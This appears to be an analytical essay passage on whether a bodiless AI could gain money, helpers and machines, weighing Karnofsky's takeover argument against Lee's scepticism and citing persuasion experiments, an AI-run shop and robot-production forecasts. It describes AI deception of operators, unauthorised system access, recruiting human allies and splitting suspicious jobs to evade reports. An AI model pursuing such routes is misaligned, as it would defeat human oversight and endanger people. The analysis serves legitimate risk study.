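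The chess results also suggest that people should give themselves time to respond. With hours to think, players played evenly against an engine without a rook that would have beaten much stronger players in blitz. An AI that acts within minutes, before anyone can check its actions, may overcome a shortage of resources that would stop it if its overseers had a week to respond.

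## What an AI without a body can get through people, money and machines

An AI may gain most of its assets after it starts, as Cortés did. An inventory should therefore also cover the assets within the AI's reach, meaning those it could gain effective control of, starting from its endowment. In the pump example, a caretaker's hands are within reach of the AI with only a message channel if a message would persuade him to use them.

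Each new asset can help an AI get others. Money earned online can pay a plumber, and the plumber may know an electrician. But every step takes time, may fail, and gives somebody a chance to notice. Writers disagree about how much a body matters mostly because they disagree about how far an AI can get this way before somebody stops it.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without bodies and without being more intelligent than people. He considers what would happen if they coordinated to attempt it, leaving aside whether they would want to.

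He starts from an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He then estimates how many copies of it could run. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the company that trained it would have enough computing power to run a great many copies:

copies running for one year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

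If training took 300 million times as much computation as running one copy for a year, the company could use the same amount of computation to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates that it could run several hundred million copies, using inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that the AI arrives around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

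The copies could then earn money as engineers, scientists or traders. Their earnings could pay for more hardware, and their research could let the same hardware run more copies, so he thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

People could still switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it. They might recruit human allies with money, promises or threats, and the allies could rent servers and buy property. Since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. The AIs might also pretend to work for the company that runs them while using its servers for their own purposes.

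The last premise concerns machines. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI systems in charge of many robots, vehicles and weapons because this is profitable or useful. The AIs would have to do little except behave well until they controlled enough of these machines.

The argument depends heavily on the copies coordinating. Several hundred million copies working for different customers, with no common plan, would not be one side in a conflict. Karnofsky states this assumption, but readers who remember only the number of copies can easily miss it.

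The arithmetic also doesn't establish that an AI would control the money it earns. When an AI does paid work for a company, the company normally gets the money. The AI effectively controls its earnings only if someone lets it decide how to spend them or if it diverts them unnoticed. So the premise about earnings depends on the premises about allies and deception.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. He says that we should worry about those people, so we should also worry about AIs without bodies. The comparison shows that someone can be dangerous at a distance. But an AI's computers are in buildings that people own and can enter to cut off the electricity, while nobody on Earth could reach the other planet to do the same.

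### The reply to "it is only digital"

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users or the internet. It could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or simply by asking them. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

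They also give examples from existing systems. When OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them, without trying to win supporters. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

These examples show that text from a model can move people around in the physical world. They are weaker evidence of effective control, because nobody directed the crowd at the parade to do anything useful, and going to a free event or complaining online takes very little effort. The crime bosses are a good example of acting through other people, but they did not start with nothing, since they had money, lieutenants and a frightening reputation before they went to prison.

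Yudkowsky and Soares think that software currently limits robots more than hardware does. If so, an AI that was good enough at controlling robots could do much more with existing ones. This view fits the case of the robot dog, which Claude could program but could not get to fetch a ball. They add that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be for them to take over, and that AI companies might hand the robots to them.

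They also think a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough for a superintelligent AI, without any robots. Whether that is true depends on how much practical skill an AI can pass on in writing, which researchers have started to test.

### A trillion dollars and no factory

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the opposing case in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. He argues that nobody can control the world without "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

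In a discussion with readers, Lee responds to Karnofsky's claim that AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilization. He argues that even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, an AI would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The AI would also have to recruit many skilled workers, who would work out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government.

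An AI could avoid neighbours by building its factories on a remote island, but it might need years to build ports and airports first, and governments would notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops could produce small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

Lee's readers responded with less demanding plans. One pointed out that he could earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. Another noted that workers in an automated warehouse already follow a computer's packing instructions, so an AI that controlled the computer could have goods sent anywhere without loyal helpers. Lee found the examples interesting but had trouble seeing how they led to taking over the world.

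Both sides have a point because they have different goals in mind. Getting goods delivered or a pump replaced takes a few people doing ordinary tasks, while an army needs thousands of people to do something extraordinary for a long time without anyone stopping them. Lee's argument applies much more to raising an army than to these simpler tasks, and many harmful goals lie somewhere in between.

Lee and Karnofsky also disagree less than they seem to. Lee agrees that people who put AI in charge of everything will be in trouble if it turns against them. His remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. Karnofsky expects people to put AI in charge of these things anyway, because of the economic gains. A reader of Lee's essay objects that the remedy would be very expensive, since it gives up much of what AI and robotics could produce. So Lee and Karnofsky disagree partly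 about technology and partly about whether companies and governments will turn down a large profit.

### From ability to influence

A failure-mode analysis from October 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by Sienicki and Sienicki, also holds that intelligence alone isn't enough. It lists what could turn a system's cognitive ability into effective power:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is the system's cognitive capabilities, a is its autonomy, r is its access to resources, d is the authority people have delegated to it, k is its coordination with other systems and people, and η is the surrounding institutions and controls. The formula is only a checklist, since Sienicki and Sienicki don't say how the factors combine. They also note that more of one factor doesn't always mean more power.

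The separate entry for authority is useful because an AI that recommends a payment and an AI that makes it may be equally intelligent and have access to the same account, but someone can still stop the payment in the first case. Written limits on authority are also weaker than they look if the system has technical access to more than it is allowed to use, or if the person who approves its requests never refuses any.

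Sienicki and Sienicki only partly support Lee. They say that an AI can have serious influence without a body, through software, organizations and people. A system of modest ability can matter a great deal if enough people rely on it. They also warn that a system's initial limits are a poor guide to its later ones, because operators often extend what it is allowed to do. They ask for evidence at each step in a path to catastrophe, since evidence for one step doesn't establish the others.

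### Persuading people in text

Of these steps, persuasion has the best evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

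The human persuaders competed for up to £1,000, and some prepared for hours. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and chose the proposals themselves.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
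| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't reliably improve their results. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each debater, online worker and tournament performer was, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI's.

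Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed, as it did for the chess engine that played blitz without a rook. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

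To get a pump replaced, an AI has to persuade someone to act, not just change their opinion, so the fourth experiment is the most relevant. Each of 2,888 people had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or the control AI. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6p over the control group, while Claude increased it by 21.3p.

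This is a large advantage over professionals, but the amounts are tiny, and the people had only just received the money. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £2 and raised an extra 21p. An AI that had to find its own listeners would need people to talk to it for that long unpaid. The researchers say that an excellent persuader may still be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade.

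The effects also faded. About four and a half months after the conversations about the charity, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they donated. The effects on policy opinions lasted a little better. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading matters much less when an AI needs someone to do a single thing that day, such as open a door, than when it needs their loyalty for a year.

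### One helper among many strangers

An average shift in opinion doesn't measure how often people would do something for an AI that requires a sacrifice or carries a risk. An AI can ask many people, so it may not need a large share of them to agree, but each person it asks could also report it.

Suppose an AI asks strangers one at a time. Each has a probability p of helping and a probability q of reporting the request, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that the AI finds a helper before anyone reports it is

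p ÷ (p + q)

If one person in 1,000 would help an AI and one in 100 would report it, the AI has about a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it, however many people it can contact. If the request looks so ordinary that only one person in 100,000 would report it, the chance rises to 99%, even though people are no more willing to help.

The figures are invented, but they show why Lee's workers who talk to the government are a serious obstacle to building an army but hardly one to hiring a plumber. They also suggest that a capable AI would try to divide a suspicious job into parts that look ordinary. How well this works depends on whether anyone sees enough of the parts to recognise the whole. The calculation assumes that a report leads to action, but one complaint about a strange email usually doesn't.

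### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, which tested language models on a butter delivery, has also been letting AI systems run small businesses to see whether they can manage money and staff over months.

The first was a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, part of an experiment called Project Vend. A Claude model named Claudius chose the stock and the prices. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let Anthropic's employees talk it into steep discounts. The journalist Riccardo Saporiti reports that Wall Street Journal staff persuaded a later machine in their newsroom to give its snacks away.

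So an AI can be persuasive and also easy to persuade. Models like Claudius might gain assets by talking to people, but they also lose assets that way, and customers who want free snacks have a reason to keep trying to persuade them.

Andon Labs then gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop in San Francisco, with instructions to make a profit. Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. Luna did a good deal of the work that a human owner would do, but other people supplied several of the assets it depended on:

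| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Money | decided what to buy | provided the $100,000 and signed a three-year lease |
| Opening the shop | chose the goods and hired contractors | helped with harder tasks such as permits |
| Staff | advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose among them | employed the staff legally and guaranteed their pay |
| Daily work | sent instructions by text | unlocked the door, stocked the shelves and watched for thieves |

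The shop has not made money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that two weeks after the opening, Luna was predicting a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the New York Times. At that rate the remaining $38,000 would last about two and a half months, although the early losses probably include some costs that won't recur. In mid-September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

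Luna's mistakes as a manager were mostly simple. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It offered to send an employee cash through a payment service where it had no account, and it posted someone's salary where other staff could see it. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee said, according to a report relayed by Entrepreneur.

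In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, says that AI agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them.

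An agent that waits for prompts is unlikely to build up resources on its own over many months. But forgetting a policy is a memory problem, which a better harness can reduce, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Luna's forgetfulness may well be fixed before the shop's lease ends.

### Jobs done and publicity

The shop is also the best-documented case here of an AI getting people to do physical work. Contractors came, the shop opened, and employees worked their shifts because of Luna's decisions. Fortune (2026) describes a similar case at a café run by Andon Labs, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. An AI without a body can therefore choose people and direct their work, at least for a few ordinary jobs.

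It is harder to say whether Luna could have done this without a company behind it. The staff have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their wages, so an applicant who doubted that software would pay her could rely on the company instead. Luna uses the company's legal identity, bank account and reputation for paying, and Andon Labs can withdraw all of them. An AI hiding from its operator would have to find substitutes, perhaps through a human ally of the kind Karnofsky describes.

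Publicity also makes the results look better than they are. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) calls Andon Market a shop with no clear purpose except to market the startup behind it. The founders told Observer that they want to find out what AI managers can't yet handle, which is also a real purpose. But a company that benefits from the attention can afford to keep open a failing shop that an ordinary investor might close, so the shop's survival is not evidence that an AI can support itself.

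The same distinction applies to any service that offers to let AI agents hire people. Only completed and paid jobs show that the service works, because sign-ups show only that some people are willing to consider the jobs. It also matters whether the AI or a person behind it wrote the request, checked the result and settled any dispute. A task that an employee of the service performs for a promotional video is very weak evidence.

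### Written instructions and practised hands

If a task needs a rare skill, an AI that hires people has to find someone who has the skill or teach someone who doesn't. Hong and colleagues tested the second option in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those who had language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

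If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with language models and five without. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A rough calculation gives a 95% range from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. But the trial does rule out the idea that these models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten failed even with their help.

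This is probably because written instructions leave out much of the practical skill. A beginner can read that a mixture should look cloudy without knowing how cloudy, or hold a tool slightly wrong and not mention it because it doesn't seem important. An AI that sees only what the person types has to guess what went wrong. People normally learn such things by practicing while someone experienced watches.

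The result is evidence against the idea that an AI could get laboratory work done through any two willing assistants. It is much weaker evidence about assistants who already have the skill. In the pump example, the AI hired a plumber instead of trying to train the caretaker. But skilled people are rarer, and they are more likely to understand what a strange request is for. In the earlier formula, looking for experts lowers p and raises q.

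Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, which mainly exchanged text with the novices. A model that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might teach much better. The trial also compared language models with the internet, which already contains many written instructions, so it measured what the models added to those instructions rather than how well people do without any.

### Machines that already follow instructions

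Some machines need no persuading. Sienicki and Sienicki cite two early systems, ReAct and Toolformer, that showed how language models can use other software. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Toolformer trains one to decide when to call another program and how to use the answer. If the program controls a printer, a payment or a warehouse conveyor, the model's text has a physical effect with no human in between. (Models that control robots directly still struggle with delicate movement.)

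What an AI can do this way depends on the permissions people attach to each connection. Those permissions are a less reliable limit than they once seemed, because in 2026 some AI agents accessed external computer systems without permission. An inventory of the machines within an AI's reach should therefore include machines that share a network with it and machines whose operators routinely follow a computer's instructions, as well as those it is allowed to use.

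An AI that gains access to a machine can still lose it. The owner of a warehouse, for example, may notice strange orders within a day and disconnect the system. Disconnecting it won't bring back goods that have already left, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in their discussion of shutdown, but it stops the AI from sending more.

### Adding up the channels

People who argue that an AI could get what it needs often generalize too far from one success. Claude's success with donations doesn't show that it could run a business, and Luna, which runs on Claude, couldn't make a profit from a shop. Luna did hire staff for the shop, but that doesn't show that an AI could hire people for dangerous or secret work.

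Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of treating each failure as if it blocked every plan. Suppose an AI has an independent 30% chance of succeeding through each of three channels. A plan that needs all three to work will succeed less than 3% of the time, but one that needs at least one to work will succeed about 66% of the time. Whether a weak channel matters therefore depends on what the plan requires. The army in Lee's example needs money, land, workers and secrecy all at once, while replacing a pump needs only one person with a key and some tools.

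In practice, these channels aren't independent. A good reputation helps an AI to borrow, hire and persuade, and one discovery by its overseers could close all of these routes at once. Treating the channels as independent therefore underestimates the chance of success for plans that need every channel to work, and overestimates it for plans that need only one of several.

Present failures aren't necessarily permanent limits. Claudius gave discounts to anyone who pushed hard enough, Luna forgot its own rules, and most of the novices failed in the laboratory. These results come from particular models, with particular memories and tools, in 2025 or 2026. Better software can fix some of the causes, such as forgetfulness, without giving the AI any new body or property. Other causes lie outside the AI. A better model wouldn't make a stranger less likely to report a suspicious request, or make a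 local authority issue a factory permit without asking who is in charge.

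## How long AI would depend on human labour and industry

If a pump that cools an AI's computers breaks and nobody replaces it, the computers overheat and the AI stops working. People currently do nearly all this kind of work. They also run the power stations, mine the raw materials and operate the factories that make chips, so an AI that lost all its human helpers would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. It could do without people only once machines had taken over all this work. Forecasts of when that will happen range from a few years to never.

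### What an AI population needs to survive alone

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR defines an AI population as self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Such a population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

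Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power stations, cables and buildings. They could grow at first by making their own code more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct more buildings and power stations. In the longer term, they would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with their own pollution, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

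Even an AI able to do this work would depend on people until it took the work over. If a model could run a power station with robots but people still did the job, no robots would be there to replace them if they died. Cotra doesn't expect the gap between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it to last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate anything that AI could do faster and cheaper.

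AI could become self-sufficient long before it outproduced humans. In another 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for a sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Although crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without farm machinery, the machinery hasn't reached adequacy, because nothing would be produced without people.

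A barely self-sufficient AI population could produce AI without people, but it might make far fewer chips than people and machines make together today. An economy full of robots could make 50 times as much as today's economy and still collapse without people if they did one essential job. Forecasts of rapid growth therefore don't directly show when AI could survive alone.

### Ten years or fifty

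In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. In her January post, she says it might exist within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion of them cheaply. He bases this on his experience of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch along the pavements. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving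 software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would be reliable enough to do without a driver.

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because of their software, as was true of self-driving cars. Software can improve quickly, and companies are now training robots by having them imitate people and by trial and error. She also expects AI to become much more intelligent in general, and so to need less practice to learn new physical tasks.

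Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what evidence would change their minds. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots produced, and how well robots work in unfamiliar surroundings. She also wants someone to record who or what does each job in the production of AI, starting with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Lee would look at the number of humanoids and what they can do, but above all at what they cost and how easily people can repair them.

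Cotra and Lee differ about specialised machines, such as robot arms bolted to a factory floor. Cotra would count these as progress if they took over more of the work. Lee expects companies to use them for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because this is cheaper than using a humanoid. He would therefore see rapid automation with few humanoids as a sign that AI will keep needing people. Lee seems right about self-sufficiency, because an AI that needs people for even 1% of the work still depends on them.

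### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Robot hands are much weaker and less sensitive than human ones. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* quotes figures showing that an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, while one of NASA's robot hands can carry 9 kg and another advanced hand only 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands the article mentions have 17 and 94 sensors. The article argues that robots with this hardware would be unable to do everything people do, even with perfect software.

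In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article in the newsletter AI Frontiers, Binder (2026) thinks that hands matter less than this. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. People have also used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill if an engineer can mount the drill on its arm.

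These examples show that a skilled controller can do a lot with a crude hand, but not that current AI is such a controller. Claude could program a robot dog but couldn't get it to fetch a ball. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Touch therefore looks like a less serious obstacle than the other one he raises, robot durability.

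A person can work for decades with food and rest, and a cut finger heals. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Wear also limits growth in the number of robots. If a robot needs a year of work to produce another and wears out after a year, that number never increases.

The AIs would also need to know how to do the work. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a specific machine from going wrong. The laboratory trial in which language models failed to turn novices into competent workers suggests that such knowledge is hard to replace with text.

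Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on these jobs, because demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. An AI that learned quickly could also do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee suspects that routine work in chip factories is mostly automated already, so the remaining work may be the hardest to teach.

Cotra's argument that profit will drive automation is stronger for chip factories than for their distant suppliers. Lee points out that people climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and work at particular mines in places like Chile. Few companies would profit much from automating any one of these jobs, so Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them. Her forecast depends heavily on such robots, unless a very intelligent AI makes them unnecessary by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. She thinks this is possible,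 while Lee thinks it might take decades.

### Workers with an AI in their ear

AI could greatly increase production before it had good robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as a rough research note, divides the growth of an AI-run economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace them and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything.

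In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and advise them in real time. It could also plan the work of whole factories. Forethought multiplies three possible gains:

- Workers might become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker.
- Organisations might become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
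- The number of manual workers might double as people whose office jobs AI had taken over moved into physical work.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X". The figure is probably too high for a quick gain. Top firms may be ahead partly because they have better machines or better workers. AI advice can't supply the machines, and the better workers are already counted in the first factor. Doubling the number of workers would also require more tools and workshops. But even a threefold gain would be large, and people in this stage would be helping to build the robots that replace them.

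Forethought expects physical production to speed up later and more slowly than AI software. Once a company has trained a new model, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to produce millions of robots. A very capable AI would depend on people for physical work at least until there were enough robots to do it.

### How long the first doubling takes

In the second stage, growth depends on how long robots and factories take to double their own number. The number of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's machines and unlimited AI to control them.

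One compares the value of factories with the value of what they make:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value it adds per year

US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip.) If the sector made only new factories and machines, it would match its existing stock in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years. The calculation ignores the cost of labour, but Forethought expects running the factories day and night to outweigh this. It then assumes that highly intelligent AI managers could cut the time by a factor of two to four, which leaves roughly six months to a year. That factor is a guess, and without it the estimate stays near two years.

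The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, because the owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, so this part of the price would be ten times as high. Building factories quickly also costs more. Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years for these reasons. It then halves this estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries might make up half the price of a robot.

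Both methods give about a year, though the note's appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years". The second method also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became common.

### What every industry needs from the others

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, avoids some of these problems by using the US government's input-output tables. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and that robots do the physical work. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow while supplying all its own needs.

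The estimated doubling time is about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. Even if the robots and chips cost ten times as much, the estimate would change little, because they make up a small part of total output.

A simplified example shows why this is so much faster than today's growth. Suppose that 100 units of machines and buildings produce 80 units of goods a year, and that 10 units wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the goods, as Binder says they do now, 16 units are left for investment. After replacing what wore out, the stock grows by 6% a year and takes about 12 years to double. If the economy invests everything, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in 1.3 years. Investing that much would make no sense today because nobody would be available to work in the new factories, but in an automated economy robots would do that work. According to Binder, an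 automated economy that invested half its output would still double every 20 months.

Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Growth would start more slowly, because few suitable robots and machine tools exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

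Binder's result and Forethought's support each other less than they seem to, because both are based on how much US industry produces relative to its equipment. Both also assume that robots can do all the physical work, which Lee disputes. The two results are estimates of how fast production would grow once robots can do that work, not of when that will happen.

Binder argues that a few remaining human jobs wouldn't limit production much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could switch to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that they could learn the job and would move to wherever it was, such as a mine in Chile. More importantly, an economy that had grown this way would still stop if the people disappeared.

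### From a million robots to a billion

The number of years needed to reach a given number of robots is

years = log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start) × years per doubling

Growing from one million robots to one billion, a 1,000-fold increase, takes about ten doublings. That takes about ten years if the number doubles once a year, five years if it doubles twice a year, and 20 years if it doubles every two years.

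The number of robots could also grow faster over time, because products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought estimates from studies of other industries that the number would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and the tenth six or seven weeks. All ten would take about 5.4 years.

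The world had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought published its note in 2025. Going from 100,000 to a billion takes about 13 doublings, or 13 years if the number doubles every year, which is within the 10 to 20 years that Lee allows after a working prototype. Lee could therefore accept yearly doubling and still keep most of his long timeline, because he thinks the prototype is far away. Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many robots AI would need. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, and going from 100,000 to 10 million takes fewer than seven doublings.

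### How many robots factories could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière's report for the research institute Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), considers what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. It assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots.

They first looked at what happened to production when war suddenly increased demand.

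| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about ×1 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
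| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about ×1 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

The estimated acceleration, based on the cases most like robots, is 1.4 to 2.2 times. This range leaves out the slowest and fastest cases in the table. For example, production of four-legged robots has been doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. An acceleration of 2.2 would raise this to about 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five months. Governments at war can order car factories to make tanks, but demand for a robot that could replace a worker might exceed any wartime demand.

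According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries. Companies in those countries could instead convert car factories in six to ten months. They estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

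The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid robot needs six reducers of one type. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other product used them. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate by the end of 2030 | Plausible but more ambitious |
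|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The lower figures in the table are more convincing because they allow for the time needed to build factories and make reducers.

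Humanoid production has kept growing quickly. If output doubled every six months, the 16,000 made in 2025 would imply about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in that half-year, or 44% of the world total, according to a market research firm quoted in Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That implies about 19,000 worldwide. Forecasts for the full year vary widely. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, while Global Times says China expects to make more than 100,000.

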